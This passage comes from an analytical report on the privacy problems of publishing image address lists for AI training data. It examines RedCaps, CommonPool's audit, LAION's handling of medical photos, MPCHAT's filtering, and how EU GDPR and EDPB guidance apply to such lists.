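Releasing addresses also saves researchers storage and bandwidth. At an assumed 50 kilobytes per image, CommonPool's pictures would fill 640 terabytes, which few universities would want to store and offer for public download. Leaving out the images reduces the risk of a copyright claim too, since the researchers don't distribute other people's photos. But they usually copy the photos at least once to build the list, and CommonPool's makers downloaded 16.8 billion before filtering them.

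A German court found that LAION, a nonprofit that publishes lists of image addresses, had not violated copyright. According to *German Court Says LAION Didn't Violate Copyrights*, the court rejected an argument that LAION was commercial because some of its members had paid jobs at companies. A court might rule against a company that used the same list.

### Tweet IDs

By 2014, researchers studying Twitter were already sharing data in a similar way. inkdroid's *On Forgetting* (2014) describes an archive of 13.48 million tweets about the protests in Ferguson, Missouri. A defence contractor and researchers elsewhere had asked the blog's author, who worked at the University of Maryland, for the data. Twitter's terms allowed people to give outsiders only tweet IDs, apart from manual exports of up to 50,000 tweets a day, so the author published the IDs.

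Researchers call fetching full tweets from their IDs "hydration", which doesn't return deleted tweets. At the time, Twitter let them fetch up to 18,000 tweets every 15 minutes, so hydrating the Ferguson archive would have taken about 7.8 days.

The author had mixed feelings about the rule. The tweets were already public, and the restriction seemed designed to protect Twitter's business, but it also gave people a chance to withdraw their tweets before the next researcher collected them. DocNow's *The Catalog and the Hydrator*, which describes a tool for hydrating tweets, raises the same conflict between repeating a study exactly and letting users control their own posts.

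Twitter's developer policy, quoted in *Deleting "Crypto Deleted Tweets"*, also required people who already held copies of tweets to make "all reasonable efforts" to delete any tweet that its author had deleted or protected. Carpentries Incubator, a teaching guide, goes further and recommends that researchers dispose of the full tweets when a project ends and keep only their results and the tweet IDs.

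Image datasets have generally adopted only part of this practice. A tweet ID replaces the whole post, including its text, whereas MMChat's files contain the full text. Releasing only image addresses also doesn't require anyone to delete copies they already have, unless the platform or the dataset's makers add that requirement to their terms.

### RedCaps

*RedCaps* (Desai, Kaul and colleagues, 2021) documents its release unusually well. The dataset has 12,011,111 image posts from 2008 to 2020, drawn from 350 of Reddit's topic-based communities. The researchers write that they released image addresses instead of images "to respect Reddit user privacy and to limit our storage budget". They acknowledge that Reddit users did not explicitly agree to have their posts used for training, and present the address-only release as one way to deal with this. They also provide a form anyone can use to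 ask them to remove a post.

Deleting a Reddit post does not remove all of its data from RedCaps. Each row of the dataset holds nine pieces of information, including the image's address, the caption, the author's username and a link to the post. If the author deletes the post, the download script may no longer get the image, but the caption and username remain in the file. The RedCaps paper therefore goes too far when it says that users keep full control because any deleted post "will be automatically removed from RedCaps". The researchers planned to publish a new version every year and withdraw the old one a few weeks later, but they could not withdraw copies that people had already downloaded.

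To protect privacy, Desai and colleagues replaced any social-media handle in a caption with a tag. But they also included the original caption in the same row, so anyone can still read the handle.

The RedCaps paper defends including usernames on the grounds that all this information is already public and no easier to search in RedCaps than on Reddit. This defense is reasonable while a post is still online, but after its author deletes it, RedCaps may be one of the easier places to find the caption and username together. A careful lab could use the link to the post to check whether it still exists, and drop the whole row if it doesn't.

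The images themselves are on servers belonging to Reddit, Imgur and Flickr. Desai and colleagues assume that deleting the Reddit post makes the image unavailable on all three, but they don't explain how this would remove a file from another company's server.

Even where deletion works as Desai and colleagues describe, it rarely affects the released dataset, because most people who were going to delete a post had done so before the release. They write that deletions are "very rare" more than six months after posting, and they collected every post at least that long after it was made. They re-collected the whole dataset in August 2021 and released it that October, when the newest posts were at least nine months old.

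The RedCaps paper gives no deletion rate. If, hypothetically, one post in a thousand were deleted each year, releasing only addresses would protect about 12,000 of the 12 million images annually. The researchers waited six months before collecting posts so that vote counts could settle, but the wait probably kept many more unwanted photos out of RedCaps than the address-only release ever will.

Rare deletions can matter a great deal to the people who make them. In the survey for *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy* (2020), 51% of participants thought that a deleted post was sensitive, damaging or embarrassing to its owner. Deletion may also be more common for sensitive subjects. DocNow's *Tweets and Deletes* (2015) examined hashtags that people used to express solidarity with different victims of the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. It reports that tweets tagged #JeSuisAhmed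 or #JeSuisJuif seemed to disappear more often than those tagged #JeSuisCharlie, but those two sets were much smaller, and the author could not see the deleted tweets to find out why. RedCaps mostly shows pets, food and scenery, so its low deletion rate would be a poor guide to MMChat, where people discuss their daily lives.

An old list of image addresses can also draw attention to what people have removed. *Deceptive Deletions for Protecting Withdrawn Posts on Social Platforms* (2020) warns that anyone with earlier copies can identify deleted posts and guess that they contain something damaging. Someone could run the RedCaps script, note which addresses fail, and read the captions and usernames in those rows. Many addresses would fail for other reasons, but the failed rows would be much quicker to search than the full list.

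### One photo and two labs

Suppose Mei's soup photo and her conversation with Jun end up in an address-only release. The dates are invented.

- **1 March:** Mei posts the photo, and she and Jun talk about her father underneath it.
- **1 May:** Researchers publish a list containing the conversation and the photo's address.
- **1 June:** Lab A runs the script, saves the photo and trains a model on the photo and the text.
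- **1 July:** Mei deletes the post, and the platform erases the photo from all its servers.
- **1 August:** Lab B downloads the list and runs the same script, which gets an error when it requests the photo.

| Who | Has the photo on 2 August? | Has the text? | Has a model trained on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | No | No | No |
| The researchers who made the list | Yes, if they kept a working copy | Yes | No |
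| Lab A | Yes | Yes | Yes, on both |
| Lab B | No | Yes | No, but it can train one on the text |

Deleting the post kept Mei's soup photo from Lab B, but Lab B still got the far more sensitive news of her father's heart pills from the list. Lab A can keep using its copy, and deleting that copy would not change the model it has already trained.

If the researchers had published only post IDs, Lab B would have got neither the photo nor the text. Under a rule like Twitter's, Lab A would also have had to delete its copies, but it would have learned of Mei's decision only if it checked again. If Mei had deleted the post in April, before the researchers' program reached it, neither lab would have had anything.

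### Images that outlast their posts

Platforms don't always erase an image when the user deletes the post, although the example assumes they do. Inkdroid's *delete forensics* (2017) examined tweets about the far-right "Unite the Right" march in Charlottesville, Virginia, and found that image and video addresses still worked after users had deleted their tweets or Twitter had suspended their accounts. In a quick test on Facebook, the blogger posted a picture, copied its address and deleted the post, and the address still worked.

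Large platforms often serve pictures through content delivery networks, which keep copies on many servers so that pages load quickly. Those copies might remain available after the original is deleted. *Redirect2Own* (2018) cites a 2009 Ars Technica article about deleted Facebook photos that remained available, and another from 2012 reporting in its headline that deletion now worked, "three years later". Platforms may have changed since then, but a researcher who promises that deletion will take effect should test it on the platform in question, which takes only a few minutes with a photo of one's own.

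Hiding a post raises the same problem. *Look behind the Censorship* (2021) describes a Weibo setting that makes posts visible for only six months. A user who chooses it after a researcher has listed a photo's address would reasonably expect the photo to become unavailable. But the photo will stay available if Weibo's image server sends the file to anyone who has the address without checking the setting. On X, as noted earlier, a link to an image in a protected post still works.

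People may also hide posts for only a few days. When inkdroid rechecked the tweets that had seemed to be missing three days earlier, 980 of them (5.9%) were available again. Twitter may have reversed some suspensions, but the author suspected that many users had made their accounts private until a wave of unwanted attention passed. A lab that ran its script during those three days would have missed tweets that it could have collected a little later.

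Even if a platform deletes an image promptly, there may be copies elsewhere. *Understanding Web Archiving Services and Their (Mis)Use on Social Media* (2018) found that, among pages saved in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, 11% of those shared on Reddit and 52% of those shared on the social network Gab were no longer online at their original addresses. The address list itself may point to a copy. Hong and colleagues traced one document listed in CommonPool to a social-media account that had probably belonged to the person it described, but the listed address was on a different image-hosting site. That person could have deleted the original without affecting the copy listed in CommonPool.

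Not everyone thinks that all deleted posts should disappear. Uršič (2016), in *The Right to be Forgotten or the Duty to be Remembered?*, discusses Politwoops, a project that kept politicians' deleted tweets, and asks whether politicians should be able to withdraw public statements as if they were private conversations. That is a good reason to keep some copies of what politicians say, but it hardly applies to Mei's post about soup.

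### Broken links and replaced images

Image addresses stop working for many reasons besides deletion. In April 2025, Hong and colleagues ran CommonPool's script on a random sample of 12.8 million addresses. All had worked in March 2023, but 21.4%, or 2.7 million, failed. If the loss was steady, about 11% of the remaining images became unavailable each year.

Broken or dead links caused 35.4% of the failures, and servers that refused permission caused 19.0%. Some of the refused images opened when the researchers tried them by hand, so the servers were probably blocking the script as a crawler. Hosts can block downloads in this way because the release contains only the images' addresses. The researchers caution that problems with their own server or connection may have caused some of the errors.

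The failures don't show how many people deleted their photos, because a dead link looks the same whether someone removed an embarrassing picture or a shop redesigned its website. More than half of the failures, 1.5 million, came from websites where the script could not get any images. Most of these losses probably have nothing to do with privacy. The list still contains the captions, addresses and other details of all 2.7 million images.

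Lost images make experiments hard to repeat. Two labs that train the same model from the same list in 2023 and 2025 will use different pictures, and if their results differ, they won't know how much of the difference comes from the missing fifth. The losses also aren't completely random. Hong and colleagues found that the missing images were, on average, slightly larger and had slightly more faces.

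Desai and colleagues met this problem before they released RedCaps. When they collected the posts again in August 2021, they retrained all their models so that the published results would match the published data. They accepted that other researchers would have difficulty reproducing their work exactly, and considered this less important than letting people opt out.

TRACE, a project on transparency in research, suggests that researchers who share only tweet IDs keep a private copy of the full data and let approved researchers see it. This would allow others to check the results, but the private copy would include posts that people had since deleted. TRACE also suggests publishing a hash of the dataset, a short string calculated from its contents. Anyone who uses the IDs to download the tweets again can recalculate the hash and compare the two. A mismatch means that the data has changed,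 but the hash can't be used to recover missing posts.

An address can also start returning a different picture. A website's owner might replace an image but keep its file name, or a host might send a grey "image removed" notice instead of the original. If the download script checks only whether it received a picture, it will save the notice with the old caption. When a website's domain name expires, someone else can register it and put any picture at the old addresses, which they could use to slip harmful or misleading material into a training set.

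CommonPool includes a hash of each image, so users can check whether the file they download matches the original. The right picture can fail this check, because an exact hash also changes when a host merely compresses the file more heavily. MMChat provides only text and addresses, so its users can't make this comparison. Deliberate replacement is less likely on a platform like Weibo than on the wider web, where a stranger can buy an expired domain and put different images at the old addresses. Hong and colleagues measured how many addresses failed, but not how many now return the wrong picture.

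### Addresses that reveal an account

An image's address may also contain information about the person who posted it. In 2009, Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at the University of Cambridge, described an example on Facebook. Facebook checked whether visitors were allowed to see the page around a photo, but it kept the photo itself on a separate server that made no such check. The photo's address contained the uploader's account number and seemed to work indefinitely. A list of those addresses would have identified every uploader's account and let strangers open photos meant for friends. According to comments under the post, Facebook later changed the address format.

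Weibo's image addresses reportedly have a similar weakness. Liangxu Linux, in *How to Reveal a Weibo Image's Publisher Using Its URL*, states that the file name contains the uploader's account number in encoded form. Knowlesys' *Using Weibo Reverse Image Search For Government Use* (2025) makes the same claim and adds that the account can be found even after the user has deleted the post. These are a republished tutorial and a company's marketing blog, so neither is a strong source. But Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, also lists a small tool, created in December 2017, for identifying the uploader from an image address. The three descriptions seem independent, so it is fairly likely that the claim is true of at least some Weibo images, though Weibo does not appear to have confirmed it.

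If the image addresses in MMChat also contain account numbers, the corpus identifies the account behind each photo even though it has no field for account names. Readers could also group the conversations that began on the same account, and these longer posting histories would make people easier to identify. Deleting a photo would not help, because its address, including the account number, would still be in the file. The tool is almost four years older than the MMChat preprint, so the researchers could have learned of the problem before they released the addresses.

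Other platforms' file names may reveal less. *A Classification Engine for Image Ballistics of Social Data* (2016) found that pictures downloaded from Facebook, Flickr, Tumblr, Instagram, Twitter and Imgur had names containing an image ID that an investigator could use to find the original online. Such an ID leads to a picture and not directly to a person, but a lab that shares a folder of downloaded images without the address list should still rename the files first.

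Hashing the addresses in the list doesn't fix this, because a script can't fetch a picture from a hash. MMDialog hashes its image keys for privacy, but researchers who do this must supply the pictures another way. They could keep the addresses private and fetch images for approved users on request, leaving out any that have since disappeared. However, they would then be distributing the images themselves, which an address-only release is meant to avoid.

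### Lapine's medical photos

In September 2022 a Californian artist who goes by Lapine searched for her own face in LAION-5B, a list of about five billion images and captions that developers had used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. She found two medical photos that her surgeon had taken in 2013. Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022) reports that she had authorised them only for the surgeon's private use. The surgeon died in 2018, and Lapine suspected that someone had taken the photos from the practice's files afterwards.

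A friend asked on LAION's Discord server how to get the photos removed. Romain Beaumont, a LAION engineer, answered that the best way was to ask the website hosting them, and added, "We are not hosting any of these images."

Removing Lapine's photos from LAION's list would have left them online, where search engines and other scrapers could still find them. If the host removed them, nobody could use the list to download them again. The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample* adds that the photos would never have entered the dataset if nobody had put them online. Publishing the list also lets people check whether their photos are in it. Lapine could find hers only because LAION had made its addresses public, and people have no way to check training data that a company keeps secret.

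But the friend had asked about the list, which LAION hosted. LAION had chosen what to include and could delete a row without anyone else's help. After researchers found child sexual abuse material among the listed addresses, LAION took the list down in December 2023 and published a version without those links in August 2024, as Hong and colleagues recount. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* also covered the change. LAION had a much stronger reason to act on those images because they were illegal, but deleting the links to Lapine's photos would have required the same kind of edit.

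Releasing a list of addresses can also increase the harm, because a photo on an obscure page may be seen by few people until its address appears in a public file with a caption and a download script. Human Rights Watch found at least 170 links to photos and personal details of Brazilian children in LAION-5B, according to Fortune (2024), and thought the true number was probably far higher. The links came from personal blogs and social-media sites. Parents who posted those photos for family and friends had little reason to expect that developers would download them in bulk.

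The advice to contact the host suits people who posted a photo themselves and can delete it. Lapine hadn't posted hers and couldn't delete it herself, so she would have had to persuade a stranger's website to remove it. LAION had a removal form, but Ars Technica reports that it was for European citizens and covered a photo only if its metadata included the person's name. The list did not connect Lapine's name to her photos, so people couldn't find them by searching for her name, but the photos also didn't qualify for removal under LAION's rule. Ars Technica notes that face-search services can often supply the missing name.

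Beaumont also suggested that people could share a list of image addresses they wanted developers to avoid. Developers could then leave those images out of training, but only if they chose to. Readers could also use the list to find photos that people wanted to hide.

The makers of a list of image addresses are responsible for the rows they publish, whoever the law treats as the controller. This is so even though the host is responsible for keeping the photo online and a lab that has downloaded it is responsible for its own copy. The list's makers can delete a row from the current version and tell known users to do the same, even if they can't recall every copy.

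Desai and colleagues let anyone request the removal of a photo from the RedCaps dataset, including people who appear in someone else's photo. Requesters do not have to prove that a name accompanies the photo. But people have to know about RedCaps to request a removal, and the researchers did not notify anyone because Reddit would have treated millions of identical messages as spam.

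## What an audit of a published address list found

Researchers who publish only image addresses have no picture files to replace when a picture needs cleaning. They can delete rows from the list, or supply instructions for cleaning each picture and rely on users to follow them. The makers of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos for testing image recognition, distribute the pictures themselves, so they could blur the faces of 562,000 people and plan to replace the old files with the blurred ones, as VentureBeat reported.

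The makers of CommonPool, the list of 12.8 billion image addresses and captions, did both. CommonPool is much broader than MMChat, since it covers shops, news sites, blogs and other web pages as well as social media. But outsiders have tested its privacy measures and counted the failures, which nobody appears to have done for MMChat.

### How the curators cleaned the list

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) set up a competition in which entrants train the same kind of image model with the same code and compete by choosing better training data. Entrants choose from CommonPool, which the researchers made by narrowing down Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages, in stages.

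| Stage | Pairs of images and captions |
|---|---|
| Addresses and captions in the archive, 2014 to 2022 | 88 billion |
| Downloads attempted | 40 billion |
| Successful downloads | 16.8 billion |
| Left after deleting sexually explicit images and abusive text | 13.6 billion |
| Left after deleting near-copies of the competition's test images | 13.1 billion |
| Random selection for release | 12.8 billion |

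CommonPool's curators deleted explicit and abusive material, hoping this would also avoid making sensitive content more accessible, but none of these deletions targeted personal details. Hong and colleagues, who audited the list in 2025, note that the curators did not use tools to remove details such as email addresses and social security numbers. The captions were the part of CommonPool that the curators distributed themselves, so they could have removed these details from them directly.

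The curators ran a free face detector called SCRFD on the pictures and added the position of a rectangle around each detected face to the list. The download script fetches the original pictures and blurs the area inside each rectangle. Gadre and colleagues found that blurring had little effect on how well the trained models performed.

The blurring happens on the user's own computer, and the user can turn it off in the settings. The stored positions also make faces easier to collect, because a short program could cut out each rectangle without searching for faces first.

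The curators tested the detector on 3,293 images. It found every clearly visible face in 90.53% of the images with faces (its recall), and 75.87% of its detections were correct (its precision). Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, did better on both, with 93.75% recall and 86.09% precision. Low precision matters little here, since a false detection only blurs something like a cartoon or a patch of wallpaper.

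A recall of 90% would still leave many faces unblurred because the list is so large. If roughly a fifth of the images show a real face, as the audit later suggested, there are about 2.6 billion such images. Missing 9.5% of them would leave some 240 million with at least one face unblurred.

### From 168 résumés to 136,000

The curators also offer a random subset of CommonPool with 12.8 million rows, a thousandth of the whole. Hong and colleagues downloaded it in April 2025 using the script's default settings. To find pictures that might contain personal information, they used keyword searches, software that reads text inside images, and Microsoft's Presidio tool. Many of the matches were wrong, so they checked them by eye and counted only those they could confirm.

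They counted résumés, CVs and cover letters as follows:

1. A search for words such as "resume" and "cover letter" in the images' text gave 3,634 pictures that they could download.
2. They removed pictures that were illegible, obviously fake or not job applications, which left 805.
3. They looked for each person online. A match needed the same name and at least three shared details, such as a city, job title or graduation year. They confirmed 168, mostly through LinkedIn.
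4. The full list is a thousand times larger, so they multiplied by a thousand. Allowing for the luck of the draw in a random sample, they estimated between 136,000 and 200,000 such images, with 95% confidence.

The commonly quoted figure, "at least 136,000 résumés", is the bottom of that range. It excludes the 637 legible résumés whose owners the researchers could not confirm, many of whom may have no public profile. If most of those résumés were genuine, the total would be closer to 800,000. These figures count images, and 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site, so the number of people is probably somewhat lower.

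Most of the 168 documents contained contact details. Of the 112 with a street address, 11 explicitly gave a home address. Some people had included a government ID number, a disability or a criminal record. Others had listed their children's dates of birth or the contact details of people who had agreed to give them a reference. The children and references had not applied for anything themselves, and probably did not know that the document was online.

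Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare hosted 134 of the 168 images. Many of these may well have been copies of files that people first posted elsewhere.

The researchers also found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates, though most of the birth certificates belonged to celebrities. They give no total for these. Guo (2025), in *A major AI training data set contains millions of examples*, wrote that CommonPool probably includes millions of images of passports, credit cards, birth certificates and other documents with personal information. For that to be true, the subset would have to contain a couple of thousand such documents, and the published audit reports no count that high. Even a smaller number is serious, because anyone who downloads the images may get some people's passports and working card numbers.

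### The faces that the blurring missed

Hong and colleagues tested the face detector by running Rekognition on 100,000 random images and comparing its results with the rectangles in the list. In 1,445 images, Rekognition found a face where SCRFD had found none. The researchers looked at all of these images and saw real human faces in 854, drawings or cartoons in 357, and no face in the remaining 234.

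| In images where SCRFD found no face | Count in 100,000 | At the same rate in 12.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A real human face | 854 | 109 million |
| A real face, with a location in the caption or image | 155 | About 20 million |
| A real face, with a name in the caption or image | 52 | About 7 million |
| The face of a child under 13 | 48 | About 6 million |

For the first row, the researchers give a range of 100 to 119 million. The other three totals come from simple multiplication and are less certain because they are based on fewer images. All four totals are for the list as it was released. By 2025 about a fifth of the addresses no longer worked, so someone running the script then would have received fewer unblurred faces than someone who ran it in 2023.

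Most of the missed faces were tiny, with rectangles of less than 400 pixels, about 20 by 20. A stranger would struggle to recognise anyone from so few pixels. But the researchers also found many sharp pictures, and screenshots with clear profile photos next to full names.

The estimate is also low because it excludes faces that both detectors missed, and about 1,500 images in which SCRFD found some faces but Rekognition found more. If the same share of those images were real misses, the total would rise to about 230 million. That is very close to the rough figure based on the curators' own recall, so their test of the detector seems to have been sound. Apparently they either didn't multiply the error rate by the size of the list, or did so and released the list anyway.

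Better blurring would have given only limited protection, because a caption can name the person whose face the script hides. In the subset, Hong and colleagues found 142 rows that paired a full name with the person's religion, race or sexual orientation. Of the 139 that showed faces, 20 had no rectangle, so the script would leave them unblurred. The script would blur the faces in the other 119 but keep the names.

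Cameras and phones often store extra information in image files, called Exif data, which can include where someone took the photo. In the subset, 102,000 images had a location field. The researchers re-examined 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6%, which suggests about 29,000 such images in the subset and 29 million in the full list. About 6% of the images with exact coordinates also contained a full name.

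CommonPool's script saves this information alongside each picture, although it garbles the coordinates, so a user would have to extract them again. The curators could have had the script discard all of it, which would take almost no extra work and, unlike face detection, involves no guesswork.

### Opting out of a list nobody told you about

Hugging Face, which hosts the CommonPool list, works with a tool from the company Spawning AI that lets people search for their material and have it removed. The curators also take removal requests through a form on LAION's website, which has a field for the row's ID number.

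As with RedCaps, the curators did not notify anyone, so people can use either route only if they suspect that they are in the list. A graphic designer who put a CV online in 2015 has little reason to search a dataset made for a machine-learning competition.

Website owners have an easier way to refuse, since they only have to add a rule to robots.txt once. CommonPool's curators write in its documentation that they respect these files, which is partly true. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so its archive should not contain pages that were off limits when its crawler visited. But those visits were between 2014 and 2022, and many sites began barring AI crawlers only in 2023.

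Hong and colleagues found that the download script did not check a site's current file of crawler rules. If the owner of a family-photo site had added a rule against AI crawlers in 2024, anyone who ran the script in 2025 would still have collected the site's pictures, unless the server blocked it some other way. A developer of the download tool gave practicality as the reason for not checking.

The script does obey a different signal by default, a tag that a server can attach to each image it sends. This tag stopped about 51,000 downloads in the subset. However, owners must attach it to every picture on the site, and the script requests the whole picture before reading the tag, so the tag does not reduce what owners pay for the traffic.

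One site in the list shows why a check at the time of download matters. It accounts for about 0.4% of CommonPool, or some 50 million images. By 2025 it displayed a login screen, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the login was there when the curators collected the images. The list still includes the site's rows and captions.

Curators can act much faster when someone else finds the problem and they are legally required to act. For example, LAION withdrew LAION-5B over child sexual abuse material and later released a cleaned version.

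### Meant for research, downloaded 2.2 million times

Gadre and colleagues intended CommonPool for academic research and did not condone using it to train models for deployment. They released the list under CC-BY-4.0, which allows commercial use with credit. On the dataset's page, DataComp says that the licence covers the list and that the images have their own copyrights, so people download them at their own risk. The licence therefore clearly permits a company to use the addresses for profit, and only the researchers' stated intentions suggest that it shouldn't.

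By the time of the audit, people had downloaded DataComp's datasets more than 2.2 million times, including half a million in October 2024. These figures cover the smaller subsets as well as the full list. They don't identify the users, and one laboratory may account for many downloads. Some people who reported problems on the project's GitHub page said they were downloading the data for a company, but not whether it was for research or for a product.

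CommonPool's curators included people at Apple and Google from the start. Apple republished a smaller selection from the pool, *DataComp-12M*, under its own licence. Its files appear to hold row IDs instead of addresses. This is considerate, because if the curators delete a row from CommonPool, nobody can find it through Apple's list alone.

The evidence about LAION-5B is better because some of its users named it. Its makers advised against using it in deployed systems without carefully investigating the resulting models' behaviour and biases. This advice evidently didn't restrict the data to universities. Stability AI, Midjourney and Google trained image generators on parts of it, and those products have millions of users, though some of these companies may have investigated as carefully as the makers wished.

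Hong and colleagues recommend that researchers choose licences restricting how others may use a dataset, though they accept that enforcement is an open question. Most companies don't disclose their training data, so a curator would rarely discover a breach. A clear ban would still give a cautious company's lawyers a reason to refuse the dataset. CommonPool's curators gave up that benefit by choosing a licence that contradicts their stated purpose. MMChat's makers did much the same when they left three different wordings attached to one corpus.

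### 153,000 images checked by hand

A smaller project, *MPCHAT* (Ahn, Song and colleagues, 2023), took much more care over its pictures. It contains 15,000 Reddit conversations in which speakers have a "persona" made up of their own earlier photos and sentences. Ahn and colleagues chose communities that mostly share pictures of subjects such as animals, plants, food and scenery. Automatic filters then removed any image in which they detected a human face, a licence plate or explicit content. CommonPool's curators, by contrast, kept pictures with faces and supplied instructions for blurring them.

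Before release, the researchers also checked the remaining 153,000 images by hand and removed 938 more. Of these, 364 showed faces, 580 showed licence plates and 8 showed explicit content, so a few must have had more than one problem. The researchers rejected images even for partly visible faces or reflections in glasses.

Like MMChat, the corpus includes only the addresses of its images and is limited to academic use. Reddit users can also fill in a form to have their data removed.

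Their checks dealt with what a picture shows, but the corpus has another privacy problem that they could not remove without spoiling it. A persona is a collection of one person's posts, and many of its sentences contain "I" or "my". One of the benchmark tasks is to work out which of 100 speakers wrote a given reply. Even with no faces in it, such a corpus can be very useful for linking posts written by the same person.

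Ahn and colleagues had few enough images to look at all of them. The following comparison assumes three seconds per image and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Measure | MPChat's 153,000 images | CommonPool's 12.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Look at every image | About three weeks for one person | More than 5,000 years for one person |
| Accept a filter that lets through 0.1% of images wrongly | 153 mistakes | 12.8 million mistakes |
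| Look at a random sample of 100,000 | About two weeks | About two weeks |

Having people look at all of CommonPool would cost about $170 million at $16 an hour, roughly what Ahn and colleagues paid for a different task. No academic group could afford this, and reviewers working at the speed this estimate assumes would miss things too.

Deleting the rows for images with detected faces works even at CommonPool's scale. The face detector SCRFD found at least one face in about a quarter of the images in the audit's test, so the curators could have dropped those rows and still published more than nine billion. Users could not have switched this protection off, and the list would have contained no face rectangles for anyone to misuse. Faces that SCRFD missed would have remained, and models trained on the list would have learned much less about people. Some competitors would have disliked that,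 but the loss might have been acceptable because the competition was about recognising images rather than generating portraits.

Checking a sample also works for very large lists, because the accuracy of an estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the list. It can take even less time than the table suggests. Hong and colleagues used a second detector to pick out the doubtful cases, so they had to look at only 1,445 pictures to estimate how many faces the blurring had missed. At three seconds each, that takes about 72 minutes, and the curators could have done it before they released the list.

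## What EU data-protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a controller to follow the rules on personal data and to be able to show that it did. Researchers who test their filters before releasing a corpus gain evidence that helps them show this. Saying that a filter exists, without giving its rules or error rate, is weak evidence of compliance.

The GDPR covers organisations established in the EU, wherever the people in their data live. Utrecht University in the Netherlands is one of the institutions behind MMChat. If a researcher there helped decide why and how to collect the comments, the GDPR probably applies to the university's part in the project, even though most Weibo users are in China. It may not apply if the researcher only advised on the model.

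In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted draft Guidelines 03/2026 on scraping for generative AI and draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which cover when data stop being personal. The EDPB took comments until 30 October, so details may change. Guidelines don't bind courts, but the national authorities that enforce the GDPR sit on the Board and will probably follow them.

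The scraping draft covers private organisations that scrape data to train generative AI, or that train on data someone else scraped. The Board left out public bodies, as well as organisations that scrape only to make datasets available to others. Many makers of research corpora therefore fall outside the draft, but they must still follow the GDPR, and the draft indicates how regulators interpret it.

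### When a dialogue or an address is personal data

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. To decide whether data are anonymous, the EDPB asks whether the information relates to a person and whether someone could identify that person by means reasonably likely to be used. Identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their names. For data to be anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero.

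The same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by a bank's collapse. It replaced their names with codes, sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, and kept the key to the codes. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte. Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB* reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) upheld the complaints. A lower court then partly annulled the decision because Deloitte had no realistic or lawful way to identify anyone.

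The Court of Justice accepted that coded comments may be personal data for the sender but not for the recipient. According to Mondaq's *It's Nothing Personal*, this departs from the earlier assumption that such data are personal for everyone as long as anyone holds the key. But the Court also held that the SRB should have told commenters that Deloitte might receive their comments, because the comments were personal data for the SRB when it collected them. Researchers who collect posts with account names are in a similar position, and they still have their own duties even if they remove identifiers before sharing the data.

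The EDPB proposes three criteria for testing whether data are anonymous. The table applies them to Mei's conversation about the soup, with all names removed, and to the address of her photo.

| Criterion | Mei's scrubbed conversation | The address of her photo |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation: no unique combination of details relates to one person | Fails, because nobody else wrote those messages | Fails, because the address belongs to one upload by one person |
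| No Linkage: nobody can match the data to other data about the same person | Fails while a search can find the original post | Fails if the address leads to her account or contains its number |
| No Inference: nobody can use the data to draw a specific, meaningful conclusion about one person | Fails for a reader who recognises the family | Depends on the photo and the text published with it |

Data that pass all three criteria are anonymous. If data fail one, their holder must check whether that failure would let someone identify a person. In Mei's case it would, because the EDPB counts a web search as a means of identification, and searching for her words leads to her account. Even if she deletes the post, her cousins could still recognise the story about the pills in the plant pots. The EDPB says a controller may need to consider identification by friends, colleagues and neighbours.

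Who can get the file also matters. In *OC v Commission*, a case about a press release, the Court considered what investigative journalists could find out, because they were among the intended readers. Anyone can download MMChat, so its makers would have to consider what anyone could find out, including spammers and users' relatives.

Some dialogues would pass the test. If one stranger comments "Looks delicious" under a photo of noodles and another replies "Thanks!", the text probably identifies nobody. But the EDPB says that if a dataset mixes anonymous and personal data and its holder doesn't separate them, the holder should treat the whole dataset as containing personal data. Sorting 120,840 dialogues would be a lot of work, so most makers of such corpora would do better to assume that the GDPR applies.

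Restricting access to a corpus can affect whether it counts as anonymous. Suppose researchers give a scrubbed corpus only to one approved lab, which keeps it secure. If the original posts are no longer online and nobody at the lab knows the writers, the corpus may be anonymous for the lab, though not for researchers who kept the account names. A contract that forbids re-identification isn't enough alone, because the EDPB doesn't treat a contractual ban like a legal one. The Board also warns against assuming that nobody would want to identify people, and expects AI agents to make re-identification attempts quicker and cheaper.

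The EDPB asks controllers not to describe data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. Qian and colleagues called Pchatbot's user numbers anonymised, but the EDPB treats everything known to relate to one person as a single record. Someone with 32 messages under one number would therefore have one long record, and would be much easier to identify from it than from 32 separate comments.

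An image address is usually personal data if opening it shows a recognisable person or leads to an account. Once the photo is no longer online, an address made of random characters may not identify anyone. But if Weibo's file names contain account numbers, as several sources report, the address will still identify the account after its owner deletes the photo. Many addresses in a list like CommonPool lead only to pictures of objects such as shoes or sofas, so such a list is another mixed dataset, containing both personal and non-personal data.

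### Who is the controller of an address list

Under the scraping draft, responsibility depends on who decides the purpose and the main methods. If a developer hires a company to scrape particular sources on its instructions, the developer is the controller and the company is a processor, which handles data on someone else's behalf. If a developer trains on a corpus that someone else has already made, each is normally responsible for its own work. The EDPB adds that a scraper is not, in principle, responsible for how others reuse the data. If the developer and the scraper plan the collection and training together, they are joint controllers.

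For an address-only release, this usually produces several controllers:

- The people who make the list are controllers for visiting the pages, downloading any images they use to build or clean the list, and publishing the rows.
- Whoever decides to put the photo online is the controller for keeping it there. This may be a platform, a shop or a surgeon's practice.
- A lab that runs the download script is the controller for its own copies and for the training it does with them.

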